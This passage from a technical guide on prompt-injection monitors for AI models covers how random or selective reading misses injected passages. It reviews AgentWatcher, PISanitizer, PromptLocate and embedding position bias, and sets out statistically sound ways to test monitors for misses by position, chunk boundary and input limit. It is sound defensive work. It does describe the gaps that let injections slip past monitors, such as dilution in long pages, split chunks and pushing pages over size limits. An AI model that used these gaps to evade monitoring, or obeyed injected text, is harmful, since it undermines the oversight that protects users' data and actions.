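Random reading is defensible for triage, where the aim is to decide which sites or authors deserve a full check. Suppose an operator has an archive of 100,000 long pages, and 1,000 of them contain an injection. Reading eight random chunks per page would find about 10% of these, or 100 pages. If people confirm the flags, the operator can divide 100 by the 10% recall and estimate that the archive contains about 1,000 injected pages, give or take 200. Head-plus-tail reading doesn't allow such an estimate because it provides no information about the middle.

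A page that passes such a check is hardly safer than an unchecked one. If one page in 1,000 contains an injection, a clean result from a check with 10% recall lowers the chance only to about 0.9 in 1,000. Triage can therefore help decide where to look more closely, but it can't establish that a page is safe for an assistant to read.

Repeated checks make random reading more useful. A forum's own moderators might scan the same thread every day, with a new draw each time. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same chunk, recall after t checks is:

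recall after t checks = r × (1 − (1 − k/n)^t)

If the monitor reads eight of 64 chunks at random in each check and r is 80%, recall rises from 10% after one check to 59% after ten and 74% after twenty. It can't exceed 80%, because drawing more chunks doesn't help if the monitor fails to recognise the passage when it reads it. Repeating a head-plus-tail reading adds nothing unless the page changes. Even with random draws, the passage stays online until the monitor finds it, which may be acceptable for a rude comment but not for an injection that needs to work only once.

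Partial reading may also be acceptable where a miss does little harm. An assistant that summarises a public thread and has no access to private data or tools for taking action can at worst give its user a misleading summary. The same assistant with access to email could forward confidential messages.

### When to refuse or hold an input

If the assistant can send messages, spend money or change files, the safest rule is to give it only text the monitor has read in full. An operator can follow this rule without refusing every long page. The system can cut the page at the monitor's limit for both the monitor and the assistant, and tell the user the rest is missing. It can release the page in pieces as each one passes the check. It can also hold the page while a slower process reads all of it, or let the assistant read unchecked text only after switching off tools that could do damage.

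Refusal makes sense when none of these is possible, for example when a file exceeds the monitor's size limit and the user's task requires the whole file. It is also the safest response when a check fails or is skipped and the system can't repeat it.

However, if the system refuses long inputs, someone could post long comments on a forum page to push it over the limit and stop the assistant from reading it. Removing code and formatting before counting tokens makes this harder and keeps more ordinary pages under the limit. The assistant must then receive the same stripped text, or it could read text that the monitor hasn't checked.

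## Can a monitor first pick out the passages worth reading?

If an operator chooses chunks without looking at the page, drawing them at random has the best worst case. A selector instead scans the whole page with a quicker or simpler method, picks out a few suspect or influential passages, and gives only those to a careful monitor. As with random chunks, overall recall is the chance that the monitor reads the target passage multiplied by the monitor's recall on the text it reads.

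Selecting passages first improves recall only if the share of target passages the selector finds, multiplied by the share of those the monitor flags, is higher than the monitor's recall on whole pages. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of the target passages that the selector finds. If the monitor catches 30% of target passages when it reads whole pages, the selector has to find about 38% of them to match that recall. If the monitor already catches 75%, the selector has to find about 94%.

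### How AgentWatcher chooses what to read

Wang and colleagues' injection monitor, AgentWatcher, runs when the assistant is about to take an action, such as sending an email. It looks for the text that led to that action.

An attribution model, by default Llama-3.1-8B, reads the user's task, all the untrusted text and the proposed action in one pass. For each token j of the untrusted text, the system calculates A(j), the attention that token j receives from the action, averaged over the action's tokens and all the model's attention heads. It then scores every window of w consecutive tokens:

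S(i) = (A(i) + A(i+1) + … + A(i+w−1)) / w

Here i is the first token of the window, and w is 10. The system scores windows rather than single tokens because many tokens of an injection may receive little attention. Models often collect information about a stretch of text in a few tokens, such as full stops, and later tokens attend mainly to those. A high-scoring window may therefore cover only part of an instruction, so the system also keeps the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It repeats this until it has three stretches of 210 tokens that don't overlap.

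On the forum page, the monitor would read 630 tokens, less than 2% of the text. The 50-token target passage would make up 8% of what it reads, up from 0.15%. Any window that touches the passage brings in all of it. However, the system discards a stretch that overlaps one it has already chosen, so it can leave out a passage close to a higher-scoring window. Merging overlapping stretches would avoid this.

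The monitor is a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reads the selected text together with a one-sentence summary of the user's task, the proposed action and the rules. The rules forbid text meant to take control away from the user's task. They exempt instructions that the task requires and text from a source the user named, such as an email the user asked the assistant to read.

### How much does selection add?

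AgentDojo tests assistants on simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Without a defence, injections succeeded 22% of the time against GPT-4o-mini. With AgentWatcher, one form of attack succeeded 1% of the time and a stronger form never did. When there was no attack, the assistant completed 71% of its tasks with AgentWatcher and 73% without it. On long government reports, AgentWatcher cut the plain injection's success rate from 86% to 6% and the forceful injection's from 89% to zero.

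These results depend on both the selector and the monitor. Wang and colleagues also ran the monitor on whole documents and on text chosen by other selectors, which cut each document into fixed segments. The table shows attack success averaged over the six collections of long documents described earlier.

| What the monitor reads | Plain injection | Forceful injection |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 39% | 58% |
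| Whole document | 6% | under 1% |
| Fixed segments with the most attention | 8% | 4% |
| Fixed segments, learned attention weights | 4% | 4% |
| Fixed segments that best predict the reply | 4% | 3% |
| AgentWatcher's windows | 3% | under 1% |

The monitor did nearly as well on whole documents, so it provided most of the protection. Selection made no difference on the government reports. The simplest attention selector did worse than no selection for both attacks, perhaps because it split injections between segments.

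Unlike most detectors, the monitor also sees the assistant's response. It is instructed to treat a response that doesn't answer the user's task as a sign of an injection. An attack counts as successful only if the assistant obeyed it, so the response often gives the monitor a strong clue even when the document is long.

Selection may matter more on longer inputs. The documents come from LongBench, whose inputs are about 4,000 to 20,000 tokens long, so most are much shorter than the forum page. Wang and colleagues don't report results by input length or by the position of the injection, so their tests don't show whether selection keeps working as inputs grow or whether it misses more injections in the middle of an input.

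Other changes had small effects. Three attribution models gave similar results, and the monitor worked nearly as well without fine-tuning. Selecting more windows lowered attack success on AgentDojo, but changing the window length made little difference. On a collection of code, two automated attacks tuned against both the assistant and the monitor succeeded 8% and 6% of the time, compared with 60% and 55% without a defence.

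AgentWatcher took 8.2 seconds per detection on average on a data-centre graphics chip, so Wang and colleagues suggest running it only before risky actions, such as executing commands or using passwords. Selecting passages doesn't necessarily save computation. By default, an 8-billion-parameter model reads the whole page so that the 4-billion-parameter monitor can read only 630 tokens. Computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters, so this takes about twice as much computation as having the monitor read the whole page. Operators who run the assistant on their own machines can avoid most of the extra reading by using the assistant's attention to select the passages.

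### The need for an action

AgentWatcher can't screen a page before the assistant reads it, because it needs an action or a reply to explain. It also can't find abusive comments on a forum when no assistant is involved.

The selector needs a model whose attention the operator can read, which rules out most commercial assistants. The operator can read the attribution model's attention instead, and attack success on AgentDojo stayed at 1% or less with assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But the monitor did equally well on AgentDojo without selection, so this result is weak evidence that one model's attention shows what influenced another.

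Long replies could also cause problems, because A(j) is an average over every token of the reply. Suppose an injection makes the assistant add a 20-token sentence to a 200-token summary. If only that sentence attends to the injection, the average is about a tenth of the sentence's own score. The parts of the page that supplied the rest of the summary could then score higher than the injection. Scoring each sentence of the reply separately would be a simple remedy, but it would need testing.

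### Influence without bad intent

A passage can legitimately influence an action. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send money to Alice but leaves out her account number. The assistant has to look it up, and the result must influence the transfer.

Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases in which the action stayed the same and only the source of one detail changed. They used a score like that of *CausalArmor* (2026), which compares how strongly the user's request and the outside text support an action. Moving the detail from the request to a tool result made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with one the user had not authorised.

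Influence is therefore a reasonable way to choose what a monitor reads, but a poor basis for a verdict by itself. *CausalArmor* also treats each tool result as one span, so it could show that the forum page drove the action but not which comment did.

False alarms remain a problem even when a monitor reads the selected text. Ahad and colleagues found that AgentWatcher could tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones when the outside text agreed with the user's request, but flagged both when the text conflicted with it. In a separate comparison, turning AgentWatcher on cut attack success from 16% to zero but reduced the share of tasks completed from 60% to 28%. This 32-point drop is far larger than the two-point drop Wang and colleagues measured on harmless inputs, though part of it may come from runs in which the monitor correctly found an injection and stopped the assistant.

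Wang and colleagues give an example of how hard it can be to tell harmful content from harmless content. A user had asked the assistant to buy a pencil set, and the monitor flagged an email from a friend who wanted a light bulb and had included her password. The email was harmless, but a monitor that didn't know who the friend was had good reason to suspect it.

A first step can also send the wrong cases to the careful check. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether an action depends on outside text more than the user's request warrants. Ahad and colleagues ran it on matched authorised and unauthorised actions. The first step automatically passed 57.5% of the unauthorised actions and 29.2% of the authorised ones. The careful check was stricter with unauthorised actions, but too few of them reached it. Overall, the system blocked 36% of unauthorised actions and 47% of authorised ones, a difference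 that could be due to chance.

### Finding instructions before the assistant acts

In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a selector that doesn't need an action. They give the untrusted text to a separate model and tell it to do whatever the text says. The model produces a single token, and the system measures the attention from that token to each part of the text. An instruction the model is about to follow should receive more attention than the rest.

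For each token, the system averages the attention within each layer and keeps the highest average. It then smooths the scores, joins nearby peaks into groups and deletes the highest-scoring group if its peak exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times to catch separate injections. The system removes the suspect text instead of passing it to a monitor.

Geng and colleagues tested the system on the same six collections, with injections at random positions. Attack success fell from 97% to zero on government reports and was at most 1% on the other five collections. On average, the system deleted 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of what it deleted was injected text. It removed an average of less than one token from harmless documents. Cleaning a document took about 1.8 seconds.

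Because the injections were at random positions, this is also useful evidence about whether position matters. About two of the 600 attacks succeeded, so even if both injections had been in the middle third of their documents, the success rate there would have been only about 1%. The result doesn't rule out a weak position in longer inputs, where dilution could push an instruction's attention below the fixed threshold.

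The method can't find harmful text that contains no instruction, such as a false claim that a malicious software package is the best one. It also can't tell harmful instructions from useful ones. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues examined 13 affected cases and found that 11 contained instructions the task needed, such as a request to pay a bill into a particular account. They suggest asking a person to confirm sensitive actions or applying another automatic check. A rule-based monitor that reads the located text would be one such check.

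*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cuts the text into segments and uses a detector to search for the injection. It looks for the shortest opening portion that the detector flags, starting with the first half of the text. If the detector flags that half, the system tries a shorter portion, and otherwise a longer one. With 64 segments, this takes about six checks instead of 64. The system then sets aside the last segment of the portion it found and searches again. A further step looks for data that accompanies the injected instruction.

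Reading segments in groups helps when a single segment doesn't contain enough of an instruction. The team's detector missed 63% of contaminated segments when it read them one at a time, but the full method recovered most of the injected text. The examples used to time the method were short, however. One of 76 words took 10 seconds, and one of 356 words took 22 seconds.

On a long page, dilution could make the search fail. Suppose the injection is in segment 10 of 64. The first check covers segments 1 to 32, including 22 segments of filler after the injection. If the detector misses the injection among so much text, the search moves to the second half of the page and never returns to the first.

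False alarms are also a problem. Jia and colleagues designed their method for text that a detector has already flagged, but their detector is a version of DataSentinel, which flags most harmless long documents. When Geng and colleagues ran the method on long documents, it kept attack success at 5% or less but took more than ten minutes per document. It also deleted so much harmless text that, on documents with no attack, the assistant's score on matching a summary to its paragraph fell from 100% to 27%.

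| Method | What the first step reads | What it could skip |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWatcher | The page, the user's task and the assistant's action | Text that affects only a small part of a long reply |
| PISanitizer | The page, with an order to follow any instruction in it | Harmful text that contains no instruction |
| PromptLocate | Growing portions of a page that a detector has flagged | Injections that the detector misses among filler |

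### Selectors that favour the beginning

An operator could also select text with embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to summarise what a text is about. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a selector could look for sections that resemble known attacks. However, the embedding of a long section may mostly reflect its opening.

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* by joining three to six Wikipedia articles into one document of up to 8,192 tokens. They put the articles in every order and compared the document's embedding with that of each article on its own. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. The table shows the results for mGTE, one of the two models they tested, on documents of three articles, before and after a correction.

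| Language | Version | First article | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Original | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| English | Corrected | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| German | Original | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| German | Corrected | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The bias was much stronger in German than in English, and Italian, Korean and Hindi resembled German. The other model, jina-v3, strongly favoured the first article even in English, with similarities of 0.79, 0.51 and 0.46. An operator who tested a selector only on English text could therefore underestimate how much it underweights later comments.

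mGTE takes the embedding from a special token at the start of the text, and that token paid most attention to the opening. The correction divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and makes the token give every block the same total attention in the last six layers. It needs no new training, but the model has to process the text twice. In documents that began with a German article and continued in English, the correction went too far and made the later articles more prominent than the first.

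Schuhmacher and colleagues tested the correction mainly on mGTE and didn't measure whether it improved search results. The correction also can't remove dilution, because an 8,192-token section contains 64 blocks and each receives about 1.6% of the attention. A harmful comment in one block would still have little effect on the section's embedding.

Embedding each comment separately would deal with both problems, because even a short comment would be the embedding model's whole input and no comment would come after another. The selector could still fail to select an injection that reads like the rest of the discussion, and the monitor would then never receive it.

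## How can an operator test a monitor for positional misses?

Published scores rarely show how a monitor's recall varies with position. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, who ran the mathematics tests described earlier, also audited 11 well-known tests of how language models handle long inputs. They found none that controlled position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks. Two make position the main variable but mostly ask the model to retrieve or track information. Two others test reasoning with partial control of position, and one mixes controlled and uncontrolled tasks. The remaining six don't control position at all, so the source document or a random shuffle determines where the relevant passage appears.

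Those tests used general language models. Chen and colleagues controlled all three factors when testing guardrails, but their results can't show how a different monitor handles a particular operator's pages, so the operator has to measure that directly.

### Changing one thing at a time

The operator needs target passages of the kind it wants to stop and long harmless pages of the kind its assistant reads. Test software inserts a passage into a page at a chosen place and records the verdict. For the forum page, the plan could look like this:

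| What varies | Settings | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Start, 25%, 50%, 75%, end | Passage, page, length |
| Length | 1,024, 4,096, 16,384 and 32,768 tokens | Passage, relative position, source of filler |
| Filler | The forum's own threads, unrelated prose, computer code | Passage, position, length |
| Type of passage | Injections, threats, other harmful content | Position, length, filler |

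The operator needs to test every combination of position and length, because position effects can grow with length. Testing 82 passages at all 20 combinations takes 1,640 inputs and about 22 million tokens. The operator can then vary the filler at only a few of these combinations. Changing the length also changes how diluted the passage is, and the repeated-passage control described earlier helps separate the two effects.

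An operator needs a separate result for each type of passage. In Fomin's tests, PromptGuard-2 flagged every attempt to extract a password but missed most injections hidden in outside content, so an average over both would misrepresent its performance on each.

The monitor should also judge each passage without any filler around it. If it still misses a passage, position isn't the reason. A monitor may also notice a passage without treating it as harmful. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, a 2026 study of language models that grade texts, separates noticing from judging by showing the model the changed passage directly and measuring how much it affects the grade. With a language-model monitor, the operator can ask in a separate run for the most suspicious sentence. If the model quotes the target passage but still answers "safe", the problem is how it judges the passage.

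### Thresholds, false alarms and unreadable outputs

The operator should choose the decision threshold on separate data and keep it for every position and length. The best threshold for Fomin's activation probe ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the collection of texts. A tester who picked the best threshold for each length would report a recall that no single threshold could achieve. A prompted language model has no threshold, so the operator must keep its prompt the same.

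If recall falls with length, an operator can compare the raw scores of harmful and harmless long inputs. If the scores still clearly differ, a lower threshold for long inputs could restore recall.

To measure false alarms, the operator also needs harmless inputs at every length, with a harmless passage inserted in the same way. False alarm rates are hard to measure precisely. Three false alarms on 300 harmless pages give a rate of 1%, but the true rate could be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

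Comparisons between monitors are fair only at the same false-alarm rate. When Fomin matched the probe to PromptGuard-2's rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 21% of hidden injections and PromptGuard-2 caught 37%. At LlamaGuard's rate of 3%, the probe caught 60% and LlamaGuard caught 27%.

Operators need to count unreadable outputs separately. For one prompt, Fomin instructed a small Llama model to reason before answering, and on attack texts every output broke off before the verdict. Suppose a monitor flags 60 of 100 harmful inputs, calls 15 safe and returns unreadable outputs for the other 25. Its recall is 60% if the operator's software lets the unreadable cases through and 85% if it blocks them. Leaving them out gives 80%, which is wrong for both systems. Chroma left such outputs out of its word-copying test, and dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo entirely because a content filter had stopped 60% of that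 model's outputs. That is reasonable for a study of copying, but an operator needs to know what happens to those inputs.

### How many inputs are enough?

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true recall at two positions and p̄ their average. The number of inputs needed at each position is:

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. An operator needs about 82 inputs per position to distinguish 80% recall from 60%, 294 to distinguish 80% from 70%, and 1,094 to distinguish 80% from 75%.

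The formula assumes different passages at each position. Using the same passages at both usually reduces the number needed, because some passages are easy to detect everywhere and others are hard everywhere. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison when two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to one monitor tested at two positions. Suppose that, of every 100 passages, the monitor catches 56 at both positions, 24 only at the beginning, 4 only in the middle and 16 at neither. Recall is again 80% and 60%, but about 53 passages are now enough.

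Reusing a few passages in many pages has the opposite effect. If an operator puts each of ten passages into eight pages, the 80 results at one position are not independent. With m results per passage and a correlation of ρ between them, they are worth only:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 80 results provide as much information as about 18 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for correlation tripled the margin of error on one reading test, which asks many questions about each text. Ignoring the correlation seems to be a common mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

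The same paper runs a null test by comparing two samples from one model, where no true difference exists. An operator can do this with two batches of inputs that have the harmful content at the same position. If the analysis finds a significant difference in far more than 5% of such comparisons, it is treating noise as a position effect.

Some monitors give different verdicts on the same input. Running each input several times reduces this noise. In Miller's example, four runs per question halve the variance of the average score, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it. Adding new passages can keep reducing the variance beyond that limit. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls a model's randomness) just to get steadier results, because this can change the behaviour being measured.

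A test with no misses doesn't prove that the monitor never misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

If a monitor misses none of the 60 passages tested at each of five positions, its average miss rate could still be 1%, because the test had only 300 trials. Its miss rate at any single position could be 5%, because each position had only 60 trials.

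### Why the worst position looks too bad

An operator should report worst-position recall beside the average, but the lowest of several measured recalls is usually below the true worst-position recall. The table shows what to expect from a monitor with a true recall of 80% at every position when each position is tested with different passages.

| Inputs per position | Lowest of 5 positions, on average | Lowest of 10 positions, on average |
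|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69% | 66% |
| 82 | 75% | 73% |
| 300 | 77% | 76% |

With 20 inputs at each of ten positions, chance alone makes a monitor that is equally good at every position appear to have a 14-point weakness. An operator can avoid this bias by finding the worst position with one set of passages and then measuring recall there with a new set.

Testing many pairs of positions also produces false findings, and five positions already make ten pairs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison the tester ran, including those left out of the write-up. Under Holm's procedure, one of its methods, the strongest of ten results must pass a 0.5% significance level instead of 5%, the next strongest 0.56%, and so on. Telling 80% recall from 60% takes about 139 inputs per position at the 0.5% level, compared with 82 at the 5% level. An operator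 who decides in advance to compare only the middle with the two ends combined makes one comparison and needs no correction.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues used an even stricter correction for 27 comparisons with one type of filler, and only six drops were statistically significant after it. With 50 problems per condition, even a fall from 98% to 74% was not significant.

### Passages and filler that mislead

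A test passage may be easy to spot if it comes from a different kind of text than the document around it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) makes this objection to tests that insert an unrelated sentence into a long document. When Chroma inserted sentences among essays, models found those about research papers more easily than those that matched the essays' subject, but among research papers the inserted sentence's subject made little difference.

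A monitor could also do better on filler stitched together from many sources than on a real page. All 18 models that Chroma tested did better when the filler's sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent text. It is safer to use whole forum threads and insert the passage as a complete comment, with a username and date like the others. The harmless passages need to be inserted the same way, or the monitor might react to the insertion itself.

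Related filler can raise or lower scores. In *UNREAL* (2026), documents that a search system picked as relevant to a question lowered scores more than the same number of random documents, and the gap widened as more documents were added. Chen and colleagues found that related filler slightly raised recall for guardrails. The operator should therefore test with both related and random filler.

Shared keywords are another shortcut. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can often find the right passage because the passage repeats words from the question. Its test avoids this overlap. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the passage says only that someone lives next to a particular museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. A passage given to a monitor might similarly repeat words from the monitor's instructions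 or stock phrases from well-known attacks. An operator can test passages with and without such wording to see how much the monitor depends on it.

Filler can also trigger the monitor by itself, and these false alarms inflate recall, just as they do when a monitor reads a page in chunks. If the monitor flags 20% of pages without any target passage and actually detects 50% of the passages, the test reports a recall of about 60%. The operator can find the pages that cause false alarms by first running the monitor on every page without the passage. The operator can then measure recall on the pages that the monitor doesn't flag, but should measure false alarms on an unfiltered sample, since removing the difficult pages would make the false alarm rate look too low. A person also needs to read some of the flagged pages, because a few may contain real attacks.

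### Monitors that recognise the dataset

Public collections of attacks are a convenient source of passages, but a monitor may have learned the quirks of those collections. Fomin studied this with 18 collections containing about 105,000 texts. Many collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognised an email archive's formatting could label its texts correctly without learning anything about attacks. A simple classifier identified the right collection 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

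Fomin trained and tested activation probes in two ways. The usual method trains and tests on different texts from the same collections. The stricter one trains on all but one collection and tests on that one. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that a harmful text scores higher than a harmless one was 0.996 with the usual method and 0.912 with the stricter one. Across four models, the usual method overstated this probability by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

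Results for a single collection were even less predictable. With the stricter method, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the injections in one collection of simulated tool outputs, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

The cause of the gap is less certain. In the probes Fomin examined, between 28% and 44% of the most important features were unstable when one collection was left out of training. But removing those features from the Llama probe hardly changed its results, so Fomin doesn't claim they explain the gap.

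If a positional test uses passages that the monitor saw in training, recall could look high at every position. Dilution could also look worse than it is, if filler hides formatting that the monitor relied on. An operator who buys a monitor usually can't retrain it with one collection of passages left out, but can test it on newly written passages and recent cases from the operator's own logs. Harmful and harmless passages should come from the same sources and have similar lengths and formats.

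### Chunk boundaries and input limits

A chunked monitor's result depends on where the passage sits within a chunk, so the operator can combine results from all 64 chunks of the forum page. But evenly spaced test positions can give misleading results. With 512-token chunks, a passage that starts exactly 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the page always starts a new chunk, so no boundary cuts it. If the operator instead puts 25%, 50% or 75% of the filler before the 50-token passage, a boundary always cuts it. At a random position, the chance of a cut is 9.6%. Shifting each test position by a random number of tokens, from 0 to 511, avoids both errors.

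To test the boundary separately, the operator then places the same passages whole in the middle of a chunk, whole at its edge, and across a boundary with 10, 25 or 40 tokens before it. The difference in recall shows how much splitting a passage reduces detection and whether overlap is worth the extra compute. With overlapping windows, the hardest place for a passage to start is one token before a new window. With 512-token windows and a stride of 463, a 50-token passage starting there should still fit in one window, but a 51-token passage should not.

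Before testing the monitor, the operator can check that the software passes on all the text. The tester puts a rare, harmless word at the start, at the end and on both sides of every boundary, then runs a plain text search in place of the monitor. The search should find the word every time. A single failure shows that some text never reaches the monitor, so this check needs no statistics. The tester should count tokens with the monitor's own tokenizer, after the software has removed any formatting, because other counts would misplace the boundaries.

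The operator can use the same search to test the input limit by putting the word at the end of inputs just below the limit, exactly at it, one token above it and at twice the limit. Less page text may fit than the advertised limit suggests, because the monitor's instructions may use up part of it and some languages need more tokens for the same number of characters. The operator then repeats the test with the real monitor and records whether it returns a verdict, an error or a "skipped" result, and what text the assistant receives each time. The operator also needs to measure recall at the longest input the monitor accepts, since good recall at 4,096 tokens is only weak evidence of good recall at 32,768.
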